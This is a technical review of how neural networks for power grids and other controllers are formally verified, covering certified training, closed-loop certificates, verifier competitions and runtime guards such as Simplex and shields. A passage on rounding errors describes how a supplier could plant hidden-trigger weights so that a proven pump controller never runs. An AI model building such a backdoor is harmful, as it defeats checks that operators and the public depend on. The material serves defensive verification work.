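A group at the Technical University of Denmark began publishing worst-case guarantees for optimal power flow in 2020. Its first work used the "DC" version of the problem, which treats all voltages as nominal and ignores losses. Line flows then depend linearly on generator outputs, so the mixed-integer encoding can cover both the neural network and the grid. This work showed how badly a trained network could perform but did not improve the network. In 2022 the group added the worst-case calculation to training. That required several networks and a computationally heavy optimisation at every training step, so it scaled poorly to large networks.

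*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) is the group's most ambitious attempt at the AC problem. It used four benchmark grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The largest has 88 generators, 503 loads and a nominal demand of 13,218 MW. The guarantees had to cover every combination of loads, with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

Giraud and colleagues compared two designs, each with three hidden layers:

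- A "power network" predicts the output and voltage of each generator, which are the set-points an operator can actually send. A conventional program then calculates the rest of the grid. These networks have 75 or 100 neurons per layer.
- A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, from which all flows and outputs follow by algebra. These have 100 to 250 neurons per layer. With two inputs per load and two outputs per bus, the largest has nearly 800,000 weights, half of which the training sets to zero.

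For each grid and design, the researchers trained two networks. They trained the first in the ordinary way, on 40,000 solved examples with a penalty for each example that broke a limit. The second had an extra penalty on the worst case. Fast linear bounds gave a ceiling on the violation over all permitted demand, and training lowered this ceiling.

AC power flow makes these ceilings harder to calculate because it involves products of variables, which also need a relaxation. For x and y between 0 and 1, the standard one requires xy to be at least 0 and x + y − 1, and at most x and y. At x = y = 0.5, this allows any value from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. Narrower ranges for x and y make the relaxation tighter. The training therefore covered only the voltage and current limits for the first 300 of its 1,000 rounds, then added the limits for generator power, which is a product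 of voltage and current.

For the final check, the researchers used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that a violation never exceeds a given value. They lowered the value after each success and raised it after each failure, stopping after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. They counted a proof attempt that ran out of time as a failure, so the resulting figures are valid upper bounds even where the search was unfinished.

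The table gives the results for the voltage networks with and without the extra penalty. Values are in "per unit", where one unit of voltage is the nominal voltage and one unit of generator output is normally 100 MW in these benchmarks.

| Grid | Generator output: proven ceiling | Generator output: largest violation in 5,000 tests | Line flow: proven ceiling | Voltage: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
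| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.21 → 1.48 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 3.80 → 3.70 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

The far lower ceilings don't show that the networks became much safer. A violation of 3,820 per unit would be 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's total demand, so nearly all of that figure must be overestimate. In the tests, the largest violation on the same grid was 0.75 without the penalty and 0.76 with it. The true worst case is therefore between 0.75 and 3,820 for the first network and between 0.76 and 4.66 for the second, so the second may be better, worse or the same. Training with the penalty clearly did produce networks about which one can prove something useful.

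The power networks started from lower ceilings. On the 118-bus grid, the extra penalty lowered the ceiling for generator voltage from 0.50 to 0.00, so these voltages provably stay within their limits. For generator output, the paper's text gives a reduction of at least 55%, but its table shows about 45% on two of the four grids.

The voltage networks produced solutions 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the conventional solver. The power networks, which still need a power flow calculation, were 40 to 140 times as fast. The extra penalty lengthened training from 19.9 to 28.3 hours for the largest voltage network but made little difference for the power networks.

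### What stayed unproven

Giraud and colleagues say they are the first to verify all operational constraints of large networks of this kind. "Verify" here means proving an upper bound on how far each constraint can be violated, and most of these bounds are above zero. For the voltage networks, the only limits they proved are never violated were the line-flow limits in the 57-bus grid. A voltage error of 0.35 per unit is 35% of the nominal voltage, on top of a permitted band that is usually within about 10% of nominal. No operator could accept that as a guarantee, and Giraud and colleagues concede that the figure may have to come down before widespread use.

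Giving the verifier more time would probably lower some of the ceilings. The researchers also narrowed the range of demand, which brought nearly all the violations close to zero for the power networks. For the voltage networks, large violations remained even over extremely small ranges. The researchers blame loose bounds, but some of what remains may be real, since ordinary tests also found violations.

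A more basic problem is that the voltages a voltage network predicts imply a consumption at each load that doesn't quite match the actual demand. Over a whole grid, the mismatch in active power, the part that does useful work, is around 1% or less. But at individual loads in the 793-bus grid, the average match was only 89.5% without the extra penalty and 84.9% with it. The study proved no bound on this mismatch. If an operator sent the resulting set-points to the generators, customers would still draw their actual demand, and the grid would settle at voltages and flows somewhat different from those the line-flow guarantee covers.

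The power networks avoid this because the conventional program balances every bus exactly. But that program works by repeated correction, and the verifier can't carry its bounds through such a calculation, so the proof doesn't cover line flows. In the tests on the 300-bus grid, the power network exceeded a line limit by up to 1.77 per unit. Engineers currently have to choose between a design that balances every bus exactly and one whose line flows they can bound.

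Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can cap a generator's set-point at its limit, so violations there matter less than those of voltages and line flows, which nobody controls directly. But capping one set-point changes the flows throughout the grid, and the proven ceilings no longer apply to the result. The proofs also assume a fixed layout of lines. Operators have to prepare for the loss of any single line, and each loss produces a different grid that needs its own proof. Giraud and colleagues also leave limits on how fast generators can change their output for future work.

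### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best measure of what verifiers can do is an annual competition, whose 2026 results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit, often of only a minute or two. A tool scores by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. In 2026, 13 tools took part and α,β-CROWN won. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven tools and the same winner for the previous year.

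In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for violations and otherwise relies on linear bounds without splitting, proved only 544. The difference in proofs is a fair indication of how much the slack in linear bounds matters in practice.

Size alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds:

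- Three tools settled all 186 problems on a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, which have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each.
- On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 80%.
- On image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs, the two best tools settled 20 of 21.
- On six classifiers whose problems the organisers had picked partly for their difficulty, the best tool settled 63%.

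The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and the competition's problems range from changing a single pixel of an image to changing all of them slightly. The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on its structure. One set of problems comes from a program that rewrites a network into another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. This supports the cautious reading of the Danish results, since what one can prove about a network can change a lot even when what it does stays the same.

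The networks that choose grid set-points are small enough for existing verification tools. The competition includes a power flow benchmark, which has networks of 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and checks the balance of power at each bus. But the benchmark covers only small changes around one known pattern of demand. A grid operator needs a guarantee for the whole range of demand, from a quiet night to a winter evening, and the bounds become loose over a range that wide.

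Language models are far too large for current verification tools. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition. The gap is wider among transformers, the type of network used in language models. The competition's main transformer benchmark uses image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, kept small because transformers are hard to verify. GPT-3 is more than two million times as large. In the competition's only problems about language, a model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and the network being verified is a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes those numbers as input. Such a classifier could filter requests to a control-room assistant, but the proof would not cover the assistant itself.

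*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found persistent gaps in scaling to large models and in real-world validation.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or incomplete answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the tool in fourth place, and 955 from a tool new to the competition. The new tool's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that reports violations. Anyone who relies on a verified result therefore has to trust this research software too. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

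### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round. The 32-bit floating-point numbers that neural networks commonly use hold about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 10⁸ leaves it unchanged. This means the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

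Rounding error normally has a tiny effect on grid set-points. Giraud and colleagues mention a type of line so conductive that it multiplies any error in voltage by 5,000. On such a line, a single rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.0003 per unit, or 0.03 MW. The network's own prediction error, which they put at 0.01 in this example, becomes 50 per unit, or 5,000 MW.

But rounding can also make a proof worthless. Suppose the last step of a pump controller calculates max(0, r + 10⁸) − 10⁸, where r is a sensible pump rate between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic the result is r, so a verifier can correctly prove that the pump always runs at 0.5 or more. On a 32-bit processor the result is always 0, so the pump never runs. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such weights, but a supplier who wanted to plant a hidden trigger could put them in.

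Ladner and colleagues had to account for rounding in their rules. Earlier competitions accepted a violation if it met the conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "violation" of it, and both could be right. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers ran every network on one fixed version of the software. If the output then missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the results of borderline cases can still differ on another machine.

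Engineers have several remedies:

- **Prove more than they need.** If the pump must run at 0.5 or more, they prove 0.51. The margin has to exceed a proven bound on the rounding error of the deployed network. In the pump example that bound would be about 4, several times the pump's whole range, and would expose the trick at once.
- **Round outwards.** The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding can never make a false claim look true. The French tool PyRAT does this kind of sound calculation, but its developers claim it only for ordinary processors, and their 2026 entry ran on a machine with the faster graphics processors.
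- **Fix the deployment.** The operator runs exactly the software version, hardware and order of operations that the proof describes, and repeats the proof after every update.
- **Use whole numbers.** A network with integer weights and inputs calculates without rounding, as long as no number grows too large for its format. The price is usually some accuracy.

For set-points, the margin probably has the smallest drawback of these, since a grid operator loses very little by giving up a thousandth of a line's capacity.

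## Tests on neural controllers in a feedback loop

The networks that choose grid set-points calculate how much each generator should produce for a given demand, one case at a time. A local controller acts repeatedly on the same equipment, so a proof about it has to cover the closed loop.

### Why a bound on one output is not enough

Let x be how far some quantity, such as the voltage of a small grid, is from its target, in units where the permitted limits are −1 and 1. Left alone, this deviation grows by 10% each step. The controller adds a correction u, so the next deviation is

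x′ = 1.1x + u.

A designer might want the controller always to push against the deviation, so that u is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative. The rules u = −0.5x and u = −2.2x both do this for every input, so a neural network verifier that checked only this property would approve both.

Under the first rule, the next deviation is 0.6x, which is 40% smaller. Under the second, it is −1.1x, so the controller overshoots the target every time and ends up 10% further away on the other side. Starting from 0.1, the deviation passes the limit at the 25th step. An engineer could rule out the second rule with a tighter bound on u, but choosing that bound requires the figure 1.1, which comes from the plant model.

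### Three ways to prove something about the loop

Write x′ = g(x) for the closed loop, with the controller's action already included. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from its target, much as stored energy does for a swinging pendulum. Li and colleagues give these conditions:

- V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ above 0

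For the good rule above, V(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.4. After ten steps the deviation is at most 0.6¹⁰ of its original size, or about 0.6%.

With a neural network in the loop, an engineer can usually prove the second condition only inside some limited box of states, and the system can leave that box even as V falls. Suppose the state has two variables, x and y, the box limits each to between −1 and 1, and V = x² + y². If the system moves from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.2, 0), V falls from 1.62 to 1.44, but the system is now outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The engineer can instead claim stability only for starting points in the box with V below some level ρ, and prove that the next state from each of them is also in the box. Since V falls, it stays below ρ, so the same argument applies at every later step. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input regions, so Li and colleagues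 have the verifier prove that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls and the next state is in the box.

A barrier function B proves safety without proving that the system settles anywhere. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0

For the water tank, B(h) = |h − 5| − 4 is a barrier function because B(h) is at most 0 exactly when the water level h is between 1 and 9 m, and the tank's guard keeps h in that range.

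The third method computes a reachable set. A program starts from a set of states and calculates a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state. It repeats this for each new set and checks that none of the sets contains an unsafe state. This proves safety for as many steps as the program calculates. If a later set fits inside an earlier one, the proof extends to all time.

Errors in the computed range accumulate with each step. In one example, x starts between 0.5 and 1 under the good rule, u = −0.5x, and the program bounds 1.1x and u separately. After one step, it computes a range of 0.05 to 0.85 for x, when the true range is 0.3 to 0.6. The computed range is −0.37 to 0.91 after two steps and −0.862 to 1.186 after three. The last range goes past the limit of 1, although the true deviation is by then below 0.22. Each step makes the computed range 1.6 times as wide and the true range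 0.6 times as wide.

### Branch and bound by hand

Branch and bound reduces this looseness by splitting the region. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the deviation falls, x′ < x, for every x from 0.5 to 1. It adds the highest value of 1.1x on the region to the highest value of u = −0.5x, which gives an upper bound on x′ of 1.1 − 0.25 = 0.85. To prove the claim, this bound would have to be below 0.5, the lowest x in the region, so the verifier cuts the region in half and tries again on each half.

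| Piece | Highest 1.1x | Highest u | Bound on x′ | Must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 | −0.25 | 0.85 | 0.5 | Split |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.1 | −0.375 | 0.725 | 0.75 | Proven |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.25 | 0.575 | 0.5 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.6875 | −0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 | Proven |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.3125 | 0.5125 | 0.625 | Proven |

The three proven pieces cover the whole region, so the claim holds for every x in it.

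The pieces have to be smaller nearer the target. The bound works on a piece from a to b only if 1.1b − 0.5a < a, which means b must be less than about 1.36a. Covering the range from 0.001 to 1 therefore takes at least 23 pieces, and no finite number reaches 0, so verifiers usually allow a small tolerance at the target or leave out a small region around it. For systems that change continuously in time, Li and colleagues leave out such a region and prove that the system enters it in finite time and then stays there. This is normally good enough for equipment, since no voltage is ever exactly on target.

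The linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses would settle this small example without any splitting, but with a real network and a nonlinear plant the verifier usually has to split. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the width of the box along each state by the slope of the linear bound along that state, then splits the state with the largest product. This helps, but the number of boxes can still grow rapidly with the number of states. Cutting the range of every state into four gives 16 boxes for two states, about a million for ten and about a trillion for twenty.

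### Training a certificate

Someone also has to find V or B. For a simple plant an engineer can write one down, but for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, researchers usually train a second network to be the certificate, often together with the controller. The standard procedure is a loop:

1. Train both networks until the conditions hold at a set of sampled states.
2. Search for a counterexample by starting from many states and moving each one in the direction that makes the violation worse.
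3. If the search finds one, add it to the training data and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, run the verifier, which returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

The first three steps cannot prove a claim, however many states they test. But they take little time and can show that a claim is false before anyone spends hours trying to prove it.

Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the counterexample loop. It often needs a specially designed starting point, such as a controller that already roughly works. It can also end with networks that satisfy the conditions but are hard to verify, because the training does not favor networks with tight bounds. They recommend certified training instead, which improves the bound the verifier computes, as the Danish group's training did for grid set-points. For controllers, the training data consist of boxes rather than points,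 and the program splits any box whose bound does not improve. On a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, this produced a network that was five times as fast to verify as one from the counterexample loop.

### Sensor errors and random disturbances

So far the controller has known x exactly. Suppose instead that it receives x + e, where e is the sensor error. The good rule becomes u = −0.5(x + e), and the loop becomes

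x′ = 0.6x − 0.5e.

The sensor error acts like a disturbance of up to half its size. Li and colleagues give a Lyapunov condition for this. If V(g(x)) is at most (1 − κ)V(x) plus a disturbance no larger than v, then once V is at or below any level that is at least v/κ, it stays at or below that level. With a sensor error of up to 0.2, v is 0.1 and κ is 0.4, so a deviation within 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 stays within it. With an error of up to 1, the same formula gives 1.25, which is outside the permitted limits, so the proof fails. The controller is in fact unsafe with an error that large, because if the true deviation is 1 and the sensor reads 0, the controller does nothing and the deviation grows to 1.1.

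Some disturbances are rare but have no useful maximum. A probabilistic certificate called a supermartingale can cover these. It is a quantity V that is never negative and whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if such a quantity starts at v, the probability that it ever reaches a higher level L is at most v/L. So if V is at least L in every unsafe state, the probability that the system is ever unsafe is at most v/L.

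Suppose the controller's command is lost at random in one step out of ten. The deviation x is multiplied by 1.1 when the command is lost and by 0.6 when it arrives, so the expected value of |x| after one step is 0.1 × 1.1|x| + 0.9 × 0.6|x| = 0.65|x|. Because this is never more than |x|, the probability of ever reaching the limit of 1 from a deviation of 0.1 is at most 10%.

This bound is valid but very loose. The 24th power of x also qualifies as a certificate, since its expected value after one step is about 0.985 times its present value, and it gives a bound of 0.1²⁴ = 10⁻²⁴. The true probability is about 10⁻²⁵, because the most likely way to reach the limit is to lose 25 commands in a row. The choice of certificate can greatly change the guarantee, which is one reason to let a computer search for it. However, like the calculation for two redundant level sensors, both figures assume independent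 failures, and a cut cable would block every command.

### A drone with ten states

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) provide a good recent test of a neural controller with a rigorous proof, which involves a drone. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, they prove a property called contraction, meaning that any two paths of the system move closer together at a guaranteed rate. This suits a controller with a moving target, because one of the two paths can be the planned one.

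Their drone model has ten states: three for position, three for velocity, three for orientation and one for thrust. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A second network of the same size defines the measure of distance that has to shrink, because ordinary distance often grows for a while before it falls. The region covers positions up to 10 m from the centre along each axis, speeds up to 5 m/s in each direction and tilts up to 22.5°. The program began with 1% of this region and enlarged that portion each time the proof succeeded. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

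Much of the improvement came from writing the condition differently. In the simplest case, the programs have to show that a certain quantity is never positive, and one can write it in two ways:

- 2p²J + 2pq + p²
- 2p(q + p(J + 0.5))

The two expressions are equal for all values of p, q and J. Let p be between 0.5 and 1, q between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. A program that bounds each term separately finds that the first expression is at most 1.5, which is too weak to prove the claim, and that the second is at most 0, which proves it. The second form gives a tighter bound because the variables appear fewer times.

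The guarantee of contraction holds only inside the region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the drone stays there. They offer a simple estimate of how close to the planned path the drone must start to stay inside. The learned distance can differ from the ordinary one by a factor of up to √50, or about 7, so the drone must start no farther from the path than about a seventh of the distance between the path and the region's edge. The tilt limit of 22.5° is 0.39 radians, so even a path on which the drone hovers level is at most 0.39 from the edge. A seventh of this is 0.056, which means less than 6 cm if only the position is off. The estimate is cautious, and the real range is probably larger. In simulations that started the drone at random points throughout the region, some paths left it, but the controller brought them back.

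The proof also puts no limit on the control inputs, which Harapanahalli and colleagues leave for future work. This matters a lot for infrastructure. The tank overflowed in the storm because the pump was already at full rate, and a proof that allowed any pump rate would have missed this. The amount of computation also grows quickly, since the method's last step checks 2ⁿ cases for n states, which is 1,024 for the drone but about a trillion for a plant with 40 states.

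### Plants with thousands of states

Many infrastructure models have far more than 40 states. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles models of that size by requiring the plant to be monotone, which means that raising any part of its state or input never lowers any part of its next state. The water tank with a fixed pump rate is monotone because a higher level or a larger inflow now means a higher level a minute later.

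Monotonicity greatly reduces the number of calculations needed. If a tank's level starts between 4 and 5 m, the inflow is between 0 and 0.5 m a minute, and the pump removes 0.2 m a minute, then the highest possible level after one minute is 5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 5.3 m. This takes one calculation, using the highest starting level and the highest inflow. Even with a thousand tanks, the program needs only the top and bottom corners of each box of states, out of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners.

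Alavi and colleagues prove that if a monotone plant is safe, and every state higher than an unsafe one is also unsafe, then a monotone barrier function exists. Considering only monotone barrier functions therefore loses nothing for this kind of safety requirement. Preventing a tank from overflowing is one example, but the condition fails if the tank must also never run dry, because an empty tank is unsafe while higher levels can be safe. Keeping a voltage within a band has the same problem. One could prove the two limits separately for an existing controller, but training a controller to respect both at once is harder.

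They also relax the third barrier condition. B must be at or below 0 in the next step only if it was at or below 0 in each of the last K steps, and it must also be at or below 0 in the first K states from every starting point. For a motorway with two segments, raising K from 1 (the ordinary condition) to 100 reduced the number of boxes required from 103,000 to four.

The table shows some of the results, all computed on a laptop. The certificate networks have three branches, each with two hidden layers of 200 neurons.

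| Plant | States | K | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, vehicle density per segment | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators linked like a 118-bus test grid | 118 | 2 | 125 | 9.7 s |
| Oscillators linked like a 2,383-bus test grid | 2,383 | 2 | 2,390 | 30 s |
| Oscillators linked like a 13,659-bus test grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Protein production in a cell | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

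Two older methods failed on all of these plants, either running out of memory or finding nothing within 12 hours. On a model of interacting species, both succeeded with two species and failed with three. The new method took 6.2 seconds with three species and 10.1 seconds with a hundred.

These are remarkable sizes, but the safety problems are easy. On the motorway, the density in every segment had to stay below 40. By the model's formulas, density settles at about 10 even at the highest permitted inflow, well below the limit. In the oscillator networks, each point's angle starts at 11.25° or less and must not exceed 22.5°. A neural controller can push each point up or down, but neighbouring points in this model only pull each other closer together. The highest angle therefore never rises without a push, so a controller that did nothing would be just as safe as the trained one.

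The oscillator networks also differ greatly from a power grid. They copy only the test grids' pattern of connections, give every line the same strength and leave out inertia. Inertia is the main obstacle because it destroys monotonicity. When two identical pendulums are released together from different positions, the one that started further to the right is soon further to the left. Generators swing against each other in a similar way after a fault. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the influences that raise a state from those that lower it. This typically loosens the bounds, because it lets the two kinds of influence vary as if they were unrelated.

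Finally, the method treats the plant as a black box and gets its data only from a simulator. The proof therefore assumes both that the real plant is monotone and that it behaves like the simulator. Traffic engineers may have good physical reasons to believe that the plant is monotone, but checking the second assumption requires comparing the simulator with a real road.

### Grid stability: proof for small grids, samples for large ones

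*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (Han, Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses a more realistic grid model. Its neural networks serve as the stability certificate, not as controllers. The certificate is an energy function, a Lyapunov function modeled on the physical energy of the grid. After a short circuit, the generators' rotors speed up or slow down and swing against each other. If the energy at that moment is below the minimum needed to leave the stable state, the swings die down and the grid recovers.

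The classical formulas for this energy work for grids of any size but fail to confirm many cases in which the grid would recover. Ordinary neural certificates confirm more of them but become invalid as soon as a line goes out of service. Han and colleagues combine the two approaches by training nine small networks, one for each type of bus, line and pair of buses, and adding up their outputs over the whole grid. When a line trips, the sum has one term fewer and the networks stay the same. This addresses a problem that the set-point proofs left open.

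How Han and colleagues check the result depends on the size of the grid:

- For small grids, starting at six buses, a solver searches the whole permitted range of states and parameters for a point where the energy rises. If there is none, this is a proof, up to a small tolerance near equilibrium.
- For grids of 50 buses or more, the program tries many sampled points.
- For the final validation on grids of at least 200 buses, none of which the training used, it again tries samples.

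Han and colleagues use samples on medium grids because a proof would take too much computation. Even a six-bus grid with three generators has 11 states and at least 23 parameters, so the solver has to search a space of at least 34 dimensions. They argue that if the function is proven for enough small grids and passes enough samples on medium ones, a rigorous guarantee for the medium ones is "almost assured", but no theorem establishes this. The sum contains a term for every pair of buses, so it covers 15 pairs in a grid of six buses and 19,900 in a grid of 200. Small errors in these terms might cancel in a small grid and add up in a large one. An operator with a large grid therefore has evidence from testing, which may be very good, but not a proof.

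Even the rigorous part depends on a simplified model, which ignores line losses, represents each generator by a few constants and holds voltage magnitudes fixed, so that only the angles and speeds change. Han and colleagues cite the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which they attribute to voltage instability, as a reason stability analysis matters. A model with fixed voltages could not have predicted that blackout. Their second application, to small disturbances in microgrids, lets the voltages vary.

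None of these proofs has been tested on a working plant. Harapanahalli and colleagues flew their drone only in simulation, Alavi and colleagues sampled simulators, and Han and colleagues describe their tests as numerical studies. Li and colleagues wrote a tutorial illustrated with standard mathematical models.

### Combining proofs about parts

An obvious way around the size of real grids is to prove something about each part and combine the results. Suppose a grid has two areas with deviations x and y, and each area influences the other with strength c:

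- x′ = 0.6x + cy
- y′ = 0.6y + cx

The engineers of the first area don't need to know how the second one works. They assume that y stays between −1 and 1 and prove that x then does too, which holds if 0.6 + c ≤ 1. The engineers of the second area do the same with the roles reversed. The argument isn't circular, because each proof assumes the other area's limit only for the present step and proves its own for the next. If both deviations are within their limits at the start, they are still within them after one step, and so after every later step. For c up to 0.4, the two small proofs together therefore cover the whole grid. They remain valid if one area replaces its controller, as long as the same claim holds for the new one.

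The same method allows each neighbour less influence when an area has more neighbours. The limit is 0.2 each with two neighbours and 0.1 each with four. This makes the proof harder for a meshed grid, where most points have several connections so that power can take another route when a line fails.

There is a deeper obstacle. Let c be 0.5. If both deviations are 1, the next values are both 1.1, so the grid is unstable. Now reverse the sign of one influence, so that y′ = 0.6y − 0.5x. The sum of squares then shrinks at every step:

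x′² + y′² = 0.61(x² + y²).

This grid is stable. But a proof that uses only the size of each influence can't distinguish the two grids, so it has to reject both because one is unstable. Proving the stable one safe requires analyzing both areas together and following an effect from one to the other and back. A chain of areas has few such loops, but a meshed grid has many that overlap, so it isn't clear where to divide it into parts.

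Engineers have derived conditions from various branches of control theory that can be checked separately for each part of a grid. Han and colleagues say that these conditions often scale by being stricter than necessary, and that reducing this strictness remains a critical challenge. For microgrids, they train networks to learn a less strict condition from the behaviour of each bus and its lines. Their energy function for large grids is also made of parts, but the proof still requires checking the total. When a disturbance travels through a grid, the energy of one area rises while that of its neighbour falls, and only the total has to decrease. For large grids, they checked the total with samples.

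## Tests of runtime guards around unverified AI

The proofs in the previous section get harder as the controller grows, and no current verifier can handle a language model. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the AI unverified and verifying the parts around it: a runtime guard that checks each command, a fallback controller that can take over, and the switch between the two. These parts can stay small however large the AI is. The proof still needs a model of the plant, and it also depends on how quickly the guard and the equipment respond.

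### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. An advanced controller, here the AI, normally runs the plant. A decision module checks each command and, if the command might be dangerous, switches to a simpler controller that engineers have proven safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the two controllers don't need the same functions. In a waterworks, the AI might shift pumping to hours when electricity is cheap, while the fallback only has to keep the water level in range.

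Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state exactly what engineers have to prove. They call a state recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. The decision module must switch whenever the AI's command could lead to either of these:

- an unsafe state at any time before the next check
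- an unrecoverable state at the time of the next check

With this guard, a plant that starts in a recoverable state stays safe. If the AI's command cannot cause harm or make the plant unrecoverable before the next check, the guard lets it run. If the command could do either, the fallback takes over at once, which works because the plant is still recoverable. Like the proof for the water tank, this argument uses no facts about the AI.

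In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. A utility that bought an AI to save energy would therefore lose the use of it after a single bad command. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by adding a rule for returning control to the AI and a way to retrain it after a bad command.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes another requirement, proof in advance that the fallback is safe. Its guard checks safety at runtime instead. For example, such a guard can accept a command only if it has already checked that a plan for what to do afterwards is safe, and otherwise carry out the last plan that passed. In one case study, the guard provably prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though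 the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### What a delay costs

The pump in the water tank example responded immediately. Inflow was at most 0.5 m a minute and the pump could remove 1 m a minute, so a guard that monitored the level continuously did not have to order full pumping until 9 m. If the change to full pumping takes three minutes, during which the pump may stand still, the level can rise by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 m, so the guard must act at 7.5 m. A level of 8 m is still safe, but if the pump is standing still, the tank may overflow whatever the guard does.

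Gaps between readings and sensor error add to this margin. If the guard reads the level only once a minute, the water can rise another 0.5 m between readings, so the guard must act on any reading above 7 m. If the sensor may also read 0.6 m too low, the threshold falls to 6.4 m.

The lower limit also needs a margin. Suppose stopping the pump also takes three minutes, and it may run at full rate until it stops. Without inflow, the level would fall by 3 m in that time, so even a guard that watches continuously must order the stop at 4 m rather than 1 m. The AI can then operate freely only between 4 and 7.5 m, which gives it 3.5 m of storage instead of 8 m. At a steady inflow of 0.1 m a minute, it can wait at most 35 minutes for cheaper electricity before pumping, instead of 80.

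The plant incurs this loss every day, even when the AI makes no mistakes. Better software can't recover much of it, but a faster pump can. If both changes took one minute, the AI could use 6.5 m.

### Shields and smallest corrections

Simplex hands control of the whole plant to a backup controller, while a shield leaves the AI in control and blocks individual unsafe commands. The plant model is used to calculate which commands are safe in each state.

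Take a different tank, in which inflow can reach 3 m an hour and the level must not exceed 9 m. The pump has four speeds, which remove 0, 1, 2 or 3 m an hour, and it can change by only one speed each hour. To keep the example short, consider only whole metres. The calculation starts with all the safe states and removes those from which no command is guaranteed to lead to a remaining state:

1. With the pump off, the best available command is speed 1, and the level can still rise by 2 m. The calculation therefore removes 8 m and 9 m with the pump off. It also removes 9 m at speed 1, because the level could rise by 1 m at speed 2.
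2. With the pump off at 7 m, the level could reach 9 m at speed 1, which the first round removed. So this state goes too.
3. The third round removes nothing, and the calculation ends.

Suppose the level is 4 m, the pump is at speed 1 and the AI sends a command to turn it off. The shield blocks the command because the level could reach 7 m with the pump off, and an overflow might then be unavoidable. A shield that checked only one hour ahead would have allowed the command.

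*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when a command would take the plant out of the largest set of states in which a controller can keep it safe. Such a filter never interferes with a controller that is always safe, so a filtered system can perform as well as the best safe controller. Real filters usually reduce performance because the exact set is too large to calculate for a plant with many variables.

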